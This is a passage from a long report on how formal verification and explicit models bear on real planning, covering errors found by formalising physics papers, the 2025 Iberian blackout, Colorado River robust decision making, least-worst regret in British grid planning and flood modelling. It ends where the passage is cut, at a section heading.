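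Tooby-Smith doesn't expect the error to have much effect on later results. Many physicists test only the J₄ part of the potential, which the error doesn't affect, and the flawed test goes wrong only on the boundary between stable and unstable potentials. *Assessing boundedness from below in the Z2 × Z2-symmetric three-Higgs-doublet model* (2026) already cites the correction.

He believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalisation has found in a research-level physics paper. Since the paper was also one of the first that anyone tried to formalise, he worries that there are many more such errors. He may be right, but the sample is too small to tell. Even if this had been the first paper anyone tried, one error in one attempt would be compatible with any error rate from about 2.5% to 100%.

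### Gas on surfaces

Chemists find the surface area of a porous powder by measuring how much gas sticks to it at different pressures. They calculate the area using BET theory (Brunauer, Emmett and Teller, 1938), which assumes that the gas builds up in layers. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022) formalised this theory, along with the gas laws and the equations of motion.

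The derivation adds up infinitely many layers. If x is the gas pressure divided by the pressure at which the gas condenses, it relies on the formula

x + x² + x³ + … = x/(1 − x)

For positive x, this holds only if x is less than 1. At x = 1.1 the formula gives −11, although the true sum is infinite. The Lean proof therefore needs the condition 0 < x < 1. Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues note in *LeanBET* (2026) that the 1938 derivation omits this condition. Bobbin and colleagues also had trouble with the original argument linking one of the theory's constants to the condensation pressure, so they assumed the link. The missing condition would probably not surprise a chemist much, since at x = 1 the gas turns into liquid and the theory no longer applies. The main gain was a complete list of the theory's assumptions.

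Formalising can also preserve a mistake. Bobbin and colleagues define an adiabatic system as one whose energy stays constant. In physics, an adiabatic system exchanges no heat with its surroundings, but its energy can change. A gas that pushes a piston inside an insulated cylinder, for example, loses energy because it does work. Lean can't detect the discrepancy because it treats "adiabatic" only as a name. The proof of Boyle's law doesn't use the definition, so the mistake doesn't affect it, but an engineer who reused the definition to model an engine could get wrong answers even if the proofs were valid.

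Ugwuanyi and colleagues then formalised the software that calculates the surface area. In an earlier study, 61 laboratories analysed the same measurements, and for some materials the largest reported area was more than five times the smallest. Much of the disagreement arose because chemists must choose which range of pressures to fit. A Python program called BETSI already made this choice by fixed rules after trying every range. LeanBET, their formalised version, follows the same procedure and adds proofs, for example that it never misses a range and that its fitted line has the smallest possible squared error.

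LeanBET and BETSI agreed to machine precision on 18 of 19 sets of measurements. They differed by 0.03% on the other, and the team hasn't found out why. The first version of LeanBET joined the data points with straight lines, whereas BETSI uses smooth curves. Every proof still held because the specification didn't cover how to read values between the points, and the team discovered the error only by comparing the two programs' results. The proofs also don't cover the program's rounding, because they apply to exact real numbers.

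Laboratories need to follow the same rule if they want to agree with each other, and BETSI supplied one without proving anything. The formal proofs add assurance that the software follows the rule.

### The physics libraries

Physlib is still small compared with Mathlib, the mathematical library it builds on. Mathlib had 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors in September 2026 (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, 2026). Physlib covers parts of electromagnetism, quantum field theory, string theory and quantum information, and has a separate area, PhyslibAlpha, for more lightly reviewed contributions. Contributors choose a starting point, such as the equations of a particular model, and prove what follows, rather than deriving all of physics from one set of axioms. Someone may later derive that starting point from deeper theory. A planner could likewise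 start from the equations that grid engineers already use.

So far, formalisation has often followed up on errors that people had already found. In quantum information, for example, researchers found a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma. A later formalisation checked a corrected proof and found further minor imprecisions.

Physics has a difficulty that mathematics mostly avoids. Physics texts switch freely between physical objects and the mathematics that represents them, and, as *AxQM* (2026) explains, a proof assistant can't check that step even in principle. *FormalScience* (2026) gives examples of AI-written formalisations that compile but lose the physics. One concerns a quantum oscillator, such as a vibrating molecule, in which the number of energy quanta is

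N = ½(q − ip)(q + ip)

where q stands for position and p for momentum, in suitable units. The AI-written version treated q and p as ordinary complex numbers, for which the product is ½(q² + p²). In quantum mechanics the order of q and p matters, and the correct answer is ½(q² + p²) − ½. The missing half is the energy that the oscillator keeps even at absolute zero. A theorem about ordinary numbers can be perfectly valid and still leave this out.

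### Numbers with guaranteed bounds

Most simulations produce numbers rather than theorems, and computers round those numbers. Verified numerical computation accounts for the rounding by using interval arithmetic and rounding the ends of each interval outwards. To three decimal places, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, which contains the exact value.

The best-known success of this method concerns three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a highly simplified model of air heated from below:

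dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

On a computer, solutions of the Lorenz equations trace a shape like a butterfly's wings and never repeat. Solutions that start very close together move apart by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 within about 40 units. After that, the computed path can't be used to locate the true path from the same starting point. Mathematicians therefore couldn't be sure whether the butterfly shape came from the equations or from the rounding, and Stephen Smale put the question on his 1998 list of important unsolved problems.

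Warwick Tucker answered it in 2002 by following paths only briefly. He cut the butterfly with a plane and covered part of the plane with small rectangles. For each rectangle, a computer calculated bounds on where the paths starting there would next cross the plane. Paths slow down near the origin, so he treated that region with a separate mathematical argument. All the bounds lay inside the part he had covered, so no path that starts there can escape. The bounds allow for rounding error, so it can't explain this result.

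Readers still had to trust Tucker's program until Fabian Immler's 2018 dissertation, *A Verified ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, removed most of that need. Immler used another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, to prove that a solver of this kind always returns correct bounds, and then certified Tucker's calculations with it. This confirmed a result that mathematicians already accepted. Engineers could use such a solver on their own equations, provided the intervals don't grow too wide to be informative. But the guarantee doesn't cover how well the equations describe the real system, and Lorenz's equations are a poor model of real weather.

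Other groups have verified more of the mathematics behind simulation. *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes* (2021) proves when a common family of simulation methods approaches the true solution as the steps get smaller. *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs about the basic epidemic equations, although a forecast still depends on the actual rates of infection and recovery.

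### An epidemic simulator with 940 inputs

The British government relied partly on CovidSim, an epidemic simulator from Imperial College London, in deciding how to respond to COVID-19 in March 2020. *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling et al., 2021) examines how much CovidSim's predictions depend on its 940 input parameters. Trying just two values of each parameter in every combination would take 2⁹⁴⁰ runs, so Edeling and colleagues narrowed the list to the 19 that mattered most and concentrated their runs on those with the largest effects.

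Three inputs accounted for most of the variation: the delay before an infected person becomes infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the time before infected people isolate. The relative uncertainty in the predictions could be up to three times that in the inputs, so a 20% uncertainty in the inputs could lead to a 60% uncertainty in the predicted number of deaths.

A government can decide what to measure first if it knows which three of the 940 quantities matter most. The CovidSim study is therefore good evidence for tracking uncertainty, but not for formal models, because the team ran the existing code many times without formally proving anything about it. Edeling and colleagues also concluded that varying the inputs isn't enough, since the model's structure and the choice of scenario add further uncertainty.

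Agreement with past data may not show which assumptions are right either. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, used a different epidemic model and found several sets of assumptions that all gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions, but very different numbers of infected and immune people. For example, ten thousand deaths could mean one million infections with a fatality rate of 1%, or two million with a rate of 0.5%. In the second case, twice as many people may already be immune, so the epidemic will probably slow down sooner.

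People also change their behaviour as an epidemic grows. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) found that a fairly small change in behaviour could delay the peak in its model by up to 50%. Choosing between assumptions like these requires measurements, such as antibody tests on a random sample of the population.

### What digital twins lack

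Engineers have a similar problem with digital twins, which are models of a particular bridge, engine or patient, updated with data from the real one. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) separates validation from verification, which in this field means checking that a program correctly solves the model's equations. Proof assistants can help mainly with verification.

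The committee behind it wants both kinds of checking, along with uncertainty estimates, designed into a digital twin from the start. Continual validation needs more research. A twin changes whenever new data arrive, so a test result from January may not apply to the model in March. Engineers also lack good methods for conditions they have not observed. They need algorithms that can handle large systems assembled from many programs, too. Willcox and Segundo, in *The role of computational science in digital twins*, summarise the committee's view that the publicity for digital twins exceeds the evidence of their success. For planners, the lack of methods for unobserved conditions is probably the most serious gap, because the records don't cover an extreme flood or a grid with twice as many wind turbines.

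### The cost of formalising a model

Formalising one page of a textbook by hand has historically taken about a week, according to *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a 300-page book would take one person about six years. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports that a research paper can take weeks, even for someone fluent in both Lean and the subject.

AI has changed this quickly. In July 2025, Douglas and colleagues began to formalise the simplest kind of quantum field theory, in which particles don't interact, using AI coding assistants for most of the work. At first they struggled to get anything non-trivial done. By December, proofs were no longer the main difficulty, and in February 2026 Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, proved Bochner's theorem, a substantial result, in two days with almost no help.

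Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, estimates that formalising one paper in economics and computation costs roughly $50, about a week's quota on a $200-a-month AI plan. That doesn't include the time people spend checking that the Lean statements have the same meaning as the paper's. Garg's system collects those statements in a short file so nobody has to read the proofs, which can run to over a hundred thousand lines.

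This checking still needs experts. Douglas and colleagues originally defined a central quantity by an integral that physicists routinely use. A mathematician who joined the project soon noticed that the integral's value depends on how one adds it up and is zero under some interpretations. The team replaced the definition and introduced systematic checks for similar problems.

Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI remains weaker at choosing definitions and designing libraries than at writing proofs, and that reviewers end up spending much of the time it saves authors. Tooby-Smith maintains Physlib and another of the three works for a company that develops formalisation tools, which makes their criticism somewhat more credible. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, which would be very hard for a person to review. About 2,300 contributions to Mathlib were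 waiting for review in early 2026. Mathlib has some paid reviewers, which Physlib lacks.

### How often formalising finds nothing

Most case reports describe formalisations that found an error. A physicist who formalises a paper and finds nothing wrong has less to write about, so published cases can't show how often this happens. A few larger collections, all from outside physics and chemistry, give some idea.

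Garg fully formalised 20 papers and found several minor bugs but no fatal mistakes. Fourteen were his own and the other six were prominent in the field, so they aren't a random sample. Even in a random sample of 20, finding no fatal mistakes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the most selective journals in mathematics. Seven of the papers omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. In 11 others, the people formalising the theorem made a mistake. AI systems, not Lean's proof checker, found both kinds of error by reading the formal statements after human review.

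In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system formalised 20 papers on optimisation, and an audit judged 473 of 494 statements (96%) faithful to the originals before anyone corrected them. The other 21 amount to about one unfaithful statement per paper, so anyone who formalises a grid model should expect to introduce some errors as well as find some.

It is harder to tell whether ordinary review would have found the same errors. Physicists cited the Higgs theorem for 20 years, apparently without noticing the problem, though few may have had reason to check the borderline cases. In *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a mathematician reports that several AI reviews of his proof missed gaps that a formalisation by GPT-5.6-Sol exposed within about a day. But the first complete formalisation relied on assumptions that weren't in the paper, which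 only a comparison with the manuscript revealed.

Reviewers can also correctly suspect an error without being able to locate it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a 60-page paper on magic squares that a referee judged very unlikely to be correct. Neither the referee nor the author knew where the error was until the author formalised the argument and reduced the doubt to a single unproved condition. In another case, Bobbin and colleagues and their journal's reviewers all missed a wrong symbol in an equation, which a reader later caught and Lean would have caught immediately.

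A fair test would take a random sample of scientific models, have one team formalise them and another review them for the same number of hours, and compare the errors each team found and introduced. The computing for formalisation would now cost around $50 per paper, so most of the budget would go to the experts on both teams.

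## What the record of power, water and flood planning shows

Formalising a theory can show whether its reasoning is valid. People who plan power grids, rivers and flood defences have the more practical concern of whether a better model would have led them to a better decision. Their own records are some of the best evidence on this, and the most detailed recent record concerns a blackout.

### The Iberian blackout

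At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators. According to the panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (March 2026), this was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage.

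Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars (MVAr). Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage around it, while equipment that absorbs it has the opposite effect. Lightly loaded transmission lines supply reactive power, so voltages tend to rise on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and less power flows through the lines.

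The events leading to the blackout began with two periods of oscillation. Operators in Spain and France damped them by cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting transmission lines, but both measures also raised the voltage, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the final report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation, from a power converter in southern Spain |
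| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation, between distant parts of the European grid |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small wind and solar units by another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, taking 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, taking 928 MW |
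| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The first 500 MW did more harm than its size suggests. Under Spanish rules, large renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties the reactive power Q that a plant absorbs to its useful output P:

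Q = P × tan(arccos pf)

At a power factor of 0.98, the plants absorbed about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power for each MW they generated. When they reduced their output by 500 MW, they therefore also stopped absorbing about 100 MVAr, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) gives this calculation and adds that the plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr. Losing those plants' 355 MW removed more absorption than the entire 500 MW reduction. Voltage rose again, more plants disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest.

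Automatic defences in both countries then disconnected customers, as intended. The designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, which makes frequency fall. Disconnecting customers helps with that, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further.

### What the studies left out

Outsiders can't simply rerun the Spanish operator's model to see where it went wrong. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that the public reports don't document which decision tools the control room had or how well they worked. The published findings do identify several things the studies assumed or could not include.

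The most important assumption is that the generators would obey the rules. *The SO presents its report* (2025), from the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, states that the operator's daily calculations always assumed that every plant met its obligations. The panel found that several large conventional generators reached the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. Suppose a planner counts on ten generators to absorb 100 MVAr each. If past performance shows that any of them may absorb as little as 60 MVAr, she can rely on only 600 MVAr in total, not 1,000. She would be planning for the bad end of a range, as in the earlier example of uncertain wind.

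The studies also needed to cover voltages at the relays, the devices that disconnect a plant when the voltage at their own location gets too high. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses, but the voltage on the other side of the transformer was too high. Albustami and Taha explain that the usual quick checks calculate steady voltages on the transmission network and don't consider relays. A control room that relied on those checks would have found nothing wrong at Granada.

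The national operator and the local networks also could not monitor most small rooftop solar systems. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, showed that many small systems switched off as the transmission voltage rose. This contributed to a rise of roughly 317 MW in the local networks' demand on the national grid.

Spain let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV at times but did not require some plants to stay connected above 435 kV, so there was no margin between the two limits. An automated check of the rules would have found this defect immediately, but so would an engineer who read both. The Spanish regulator had also confirmed that such voltages could occur, so a lack of formal methods does not explain why the rules stayed in force.

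### How one wrong number hides a cascade

A small example shows why relay settings matter. Suppose four plants disconnect at 419, 421, 423 and 425 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2.5 kV. A disturbance lifts the voltage from 417 to 420 kV. The first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 422.5 kV. The other three then disconnect in turn, and the voltage ends at 430 kV.

If the operator's records wrongly put the first plant's setting at 440 kV but have the other three right, the voltage in the model stops at 420 kV and no plant disconnects. The equations are the same as with the correct records, and a proof from the wrong records would still be valid. If the operator instead recorded the first setting as unknown but between 415 and 440 kV, the model could not rule out the cascade, and it would show which plant to inspect.

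Albustami and Taha built a method that does roughly this for full-size networks. For each possible disturbance, it calculates the voltage at every relay over the short period before the relay would act. It uses bounds when the settings are uncertain and reports when the data are too poor to support a conclusion. If a fast adjustment of reactive power could stop the cascade, the method finds the cheapest one. In simulations of four standard test networks and a 2,000-node network that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every disturbance that led to a second disconnection within the same short period, and it never classified as safe a plant that then disconnected.

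This is the strongest case in the blackout's aftermath for an explicit model that allows for Knightian uncertainty. The method gives a planner a safety margin in kilovolts at each plant and does not involve a proof about an AI. But researchers have only tested it against other simulations, where they knew the true settings. On the real Spanish network, it might have reported insufficient data for many plants. Operators could have acted on such a report, though probably not within half an hour.

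A much simpler tool, an alarm for unstable voltage, might also have helped. Rouco, Echavarren and Lobato (2026), in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, found signs of unstable voltage as early as 31 January, nearly three months before the collapse. The voltage alone doesn't reveal the instability, so they propose alarms based on how fast the voltage changes and on the frequencies in its fluctuations. Such alarms need good measurements but no model of the grid. Operators would have learned from them that something was wrong, but not which remedy would work.

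Explicit models did help to choose remedies after the blackout. The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and that more inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with the rest of Europe's. Inertia comes from heavy rotating machines and slows changes in frequency. Some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of it, and a government that acted on that explanation could have spent heavily on the wrong equipment. The panel used ordinary engineering simulations without formal proofs.

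### Plant models that don't match the plants

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, has measured how well models of power plants match the plants' actual behaviour. Solar, wind and battery plants connect to the grid through inverters, whose behaviour depends mostly on software settings. Since 2016, NERC has analysed ten large disturbances in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. NERC (2025) lists poor models and studies among the contributing causes.

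In 2024, NERC asked plant owners for their equipment settings and compared the data for 150 plants with the model files planners use for a whole interconnected grid.

| Setting | Share of grid-wide models that match the owner's reported field setting |
|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency at all | 87% |
| How strongly it reduces output when frequency is high | 30% |
| How strongly it raises output when frequency is low | 46% |
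| How far frequency must fall before it responds | 35% |
| How far frequency must rise before it responds | 33% |
| Voltage at which it enters low-voltage mode | 27% |
| Voltage at which it enters high-voltage mode | 37% |

So the models were usually right that a plant would respond, but not about when or by how much. The figures don't show how large the differences were, and some may have been too small to matter. Some of the reported field settings may also be wrong, because many owners didn't have the data and relied on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. In that case, a planner still wouldn't know how the plant behaves.

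The results also show that consistency checks can miss errors. For the high-voltage setting, the model data that owners typed in matched their own model files 95% of the time, but only 44% of the typed values matched the field settings. A checker that compared only the two model records would have missed most of these errors, because finding them required comparing the models with the equipment.

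About two-thirds of the protection settings did not use the full range that the inverters could withstand, so plants may disconnect during disturbances their equipment could ride through. An accurate model would let the planner foresee this. The owner could also fix the problem, often without a model, by changing the setting.

### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

Engineers could correct a relay setting with better measurements, but no measurement today can determine how much rain will fall in 2050. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making for such cases. Planners use it to find plans that work acceptably across many futures, without first having to agree how likely each future is.

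The US Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the large dams on the Colorado River, applied it in a study with the seven states that share the river. Nearly 40 million people depend on the river's water. RAND's analysts, led by David Groves, described the work in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013).

The participants began by agreeing on what would count as failure. One test was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, would fall below 1,000 feet above sea level. Another was whether the upper states would fail to pass 75 million acre-feet of water to the lower states over ten years. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.)

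They then built the futures. The study had 1,959 possible sequences of river flow, which came from measurements since 1906, tree rings and climate models. It combined them with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs, which gives

1,959 × 6 × 2 = 23,508 futures

The analysts ran existing policy through all of these on the Bureau's river simulator and marked each future in which the policy failed. They then used a search program to look for simple conditions that most of the failures shared. Such a condition should have high coverage, meaning it includes most of the failures, and high density, meaning most of the futures it includes are failures. Suppose a policy fails in 200 futures, and the condition "average flow below some level" includes 180 futures, of which 150 are failures. The condition's coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/180, or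 83%.

Lake Mead was in danger if the long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow averaged less than 13 million over an eight-year drought. The average over the previous century was about 15 million, so the lake could be in danger without any drastic change in climate. The upper states' deliveries were in danger only if the long-term average fell below 13.8 million and an eight-year drought averaged less than 11.2 million.

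Finally, the analysts tested combinations of measures, such as conservation, water reuse and desalination, to see which failures each combination would prevent. Planners can repeat this step, adding measures against the remaining failures until the extra protection is no longer worth the cost.

Planners consider probabilities only at the end, if at all. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would save $4 billion in a dry future but nothing in a wet one. It is worthwhile if the chance of a dry future is above 25%. People who disagree about whether that chance is 30% or 60% can still agree to go ahead.

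The Bureau and the states used the study to give priority to measures that were useful in almost every future, mainly conservation in cities and on farms, instead of choosing a single plan for the next 50 years. They could leave more expensive projects until there were clearer warning signs from the river. In 2013, they set up working groups to pursue conservation, and the following year the Bureau and four large water suppliers began an $11 million programme that paid users to leave water in the river. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, because a drought was already under way and much of the published account comes from RAND, which invented the method.

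The warning about Lake Mead has held up well. Flows since 2000 have averaged roughly 12 million acre-feet a year, well inside the dangerous range, and in 2022 the lake fell to about 1,040 feet, which was then its lowest level since it first filled in the 1930s.

The large number of futures can give a false sense of precision. Of the 1,959 flow sequences, 1,244 came from one way of using the tree-ring record, so the share of futures in which a plan fails depends partly on how many sequences each source supplied and isn't the probability of failure. All the futures also ran through one simulator, so an error in it would affect every result. The 100,000 stem-cell networks had the same problem because they shared some assumptions. A more carefully audited river model might reduce such errors, but the method worked with the model the Bureau already had.

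### Least-worst regret in British grid planning

British planners had a similar problem on a smaller scale. From 2016, National Grid, which then ran Britain's electricity transmission system, published a yearly assessment of which network upgrades should go ahead and which should wait. An upgrade's value depends on how quickly wind farms and electric vehicles spread. National Grid described this with four scenarios but didn't assign them probabilities.

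It chose between upgrades by least-worst regret. The regret of an option in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best option in that scenario. The planner chooses the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

Suppose there are two scenarios. Costs are in millions of pounds and include construction and payments to wind farms that must switch off when the network is full.

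| Option | Cost if wind grows slowly | Cost if wind grows fast | Regret, slow | Regret, fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 500 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Small upgrade | 180 | 320 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Large upgrade | 230 | 250 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

The small upgrade is selected because it is never more than £80 million worse than the best choice. Choosing this way is attractive because nobody has to invent a probability, a regulator can check the arithmetic in minutes, and next year's assessment can correct a mistake before it becomes very expensive.

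The method also has serious faults. Stan Zachary, a mathematician who has worked on British energy planning, set out several in *Least Worst Regret Analysis for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2016). One is that an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose an engineer proposes an offshore cable that would cost £400 million in the slow scenario and £180 million in the fast one.

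| Option | Regret, slow | Regret, fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 320 | 320 |
| Small upgrade | 80 | 140 | 140 |
| Large upgrade | 130 | 70 | 130 |
| Offshore cable | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The method rejects the cable but now ranks the large upgrade above the small one, even though the upgrades and the available information about wind are unchanged.

Probabilities also matter even when the planner doesn't use them. If p is the chance of fast growth, the small upgrade has the lowest average cost of the original three options only when p is between about 31% and 42%. Above 42%, the large upgrade is best until the offshore cable overtakes it at about 71%. A planner who chooses the small upgrade therefore acts as if she had a fairly precise opinion about wind, even though she chose the method because she didn't have one.

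The choice also depends heavily on the most extreme scenarios. Adding an implausible one can change the answer, while scenarios between the extremes may have no effect. Planners would do better to publish the ranges of p over which each option is best, which takes no more work once they have the costs. This would keep the uncertainty visible and show how much the decision depends on it. A formal world model could improve the costs in the table, but it wouldn't fix a poor rule for choosing between the options.

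### Floods across three networks

Grid planners work on one network, but floods affect several at once, and the owners seldom know how their networks depend on each other. The Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo) was a British project to model these dependencies. It began in 2021 as part of the National Digital Twin programme and combined asset data from Anglian Water, the telecoms company BT and the electricity distributor UK Power Networks for part of eastern England.

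The model starts with a map of flood depths under a given climate scenario. It estimates which assets the water would disable, then traces how those failures spread between networks. For example, a flooded substation may cut power to a pumping station that is still dry, and a telephone exchange may fail some hours later when its batteries run out. There were few records of the water depth at which each kind of equipment fails, so the team relied partly on engineers' judgement.

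Suppose a pumping station has a 1% chance of flooding each year and the substation that powers it has a 2% chance, and the two never flood together. The water company expects to lose the station in 3% of years. Protecting the pumps reduces this to 2%, whereas protecting the substation reduces it to 1% and also keeps a telephone exchange that it supplies running. The water company can't discover this from its own data, and the electricity company has little reason to look for it. A joint model could change which site gets a flood wall and who should pay for it.

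CReDo is the clearest example here of a compositional model with an obvious use in planning. It showed that companies can reconcile the need for secrecy with the need to cooperate, but as a demonstration it can't show how much damage such a model would prevent in a real flood. Much of the work was legal and organisational, since the companies had to agree on terms for sharing sensitive data. The public version of the model used invented data. A common modelling language could make it easier to connect a fourth company's network, but that company would still have to agree to take part.

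### Dalrymple's case for guarantees on the grid

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), published five weeks after the Iberian blackout, argues for mathematical guarantees in power grids. Dalrymple says human operators watch thousands of measurements and rely on simple automatic rules, but don't know how close the grid is to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants running and waste renewable energy. He says an AI could respond within milliseconds and use batteries better, but he thinks testing can't make it safe enough, partly because repairs after a failed test can introduce new faults.

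He therefore proposes the guaranteed-safe approach, in which a powerful AI produces a narrow controller for one grid and a proof that the controller keeps the grid within its limits.

The blackout supports part of this. Events in the last minute moved too fast for people to respond. At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was in use. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and had no time to do it. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Faster automatic control would probably have helped a great deal, but it would not have required AI, because automatic switching and generators that respond to voltage are established technology. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended solutions as already deployable.

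Before investigators had established the cause, Dalrymple suggested that AI could help with storage and stable frequency. The actual problem was high voltage. One of his illustrative safety requirements is that voltage must never drop below a certain level. A controller proven to meet only that requirement could still have let the voltage rise until plants disconnected. Engineers would surely add an upper limit to a real specification, but they might have applied it to the transmission network and not to the far side of the Granada transformer.

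Dalrymple says clearly that the guarantee holds only while the grid behaves consistently with the mathematical model. The North American figures suggest that this condition is hard to meet. If barely a third of the high-voltage settings in grid-wide models match the equipment, a proof based on those models would often not apply to the real grid. A cautious model could allow every setting to vary within a wide range, but the controller might then have to run so many extra gas plants that operators would lose the savings he hopes for.

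His point that operators don't know their margin is the most useful one for planners, and it doesn't depend on proving anything about an AI. If a model could reliably show that the nearest relay was 2 kV from disconnecting, that information would be as useful to a human operator as to a verified controller.

### Data, access and institutions

Some failures in these records come from the modelling. Checks of steady transmission voltages can't represent a fast cascade at the relays, and defence plans for low frequency don't stop high voltage. Better mathematics helps with both, but the other failures have different remedies.

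| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage checks left out relays and their timing | Modelling | A dynamic model that includes them |
| Network upgrades changed rank when someone added an option | Decision rule | A rule that compares costs over a range of probabilities |
| Model files didn't match field settings | Data | Inspecting and testing plants |
| Operators couldn't monitor rooftop solar | Data | Measurements, or limits agreed with manufacturers |
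| Investigators lacked fault records | Access | A duty to keep and share them |
| Renewable plants didn't control voltage | Institution | A change in the rules |

Renewable plants were technically able to support the voltage, but the rules didn't require it. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), the Spanish operator had already identified this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve new requirements. They came on 12 June 2025, more than six weeks after the blackout. The operator had found the problem without a better model, though one might have strengthened the case for acting sooner.

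Decisions the day before made matters worse. EPRI reports that one generator became unavailable the night before the blackout and nobody replaced it, which left fewer scheduled plants to control voltage than on any earlier day of 2025. Rinnovabili's *A miscalculation was among the real causes of the Spanish blackout* reports that a Spanish government committee blamed, among other things, a miscalculation of how much conventional plant the grid needed to control voltage. Red Eléctrica replies that the plants it scheduled would have been sufficient if they had done what the rules required. Both could be right about the arithmetic, since they disagree about whether a planner should assume that every plant follows the rules. With a formal model, the planner would have had to write that assumption down, and an auditor might then have challenged it.

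The parties have financial reasons to disagree. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations, sponsored EPRI's review. The operator denies that its conduct caused the blackout (Red Eléctrica, 2026). Spain's regulator has opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies, and El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported in December 2026 that the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements. Planners can't count on a plant's owner to volunteer an accurate model of the plant when the owner may be fined for how it behaved.

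Some companies told the investigators that they had no fault records, and pv magazine reports that gaps in the data kept the panel from finding out why some plants disconnected. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's finding that nobody had tested the recovery plan in full before it was needed. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain using local power stations failed. A simulation can help to design a restart, but only a real test can show that a particular generator won't start or that the telephones don't work.

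North America has had similar difficulty getting owners to act. NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) notes that owners were not following NERC's voluntary recommendations. The actions in the alert are voluntary too, although NERC has been working on mandatory standards. In 2024, NERC sent owners a questionnaire asking for basic settings that it expected them to have on file. So few replied by the deadline that NERC had to extend it by two months.

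## What ARIA's pilot projects found

None of the planners in these records had a model made for guaranteed-safe AI. ARIA funded pilot projects to find out whether such models would be worth money to people who ship medicines, balance power networks or maintain bridges. The pilots found useful facts about how these people work, and one produced a promising way to train grid controllers. But as of late 2026, no team seems to have published measurements of how much a formal world model saved anyone.

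### The 2024 call for applications

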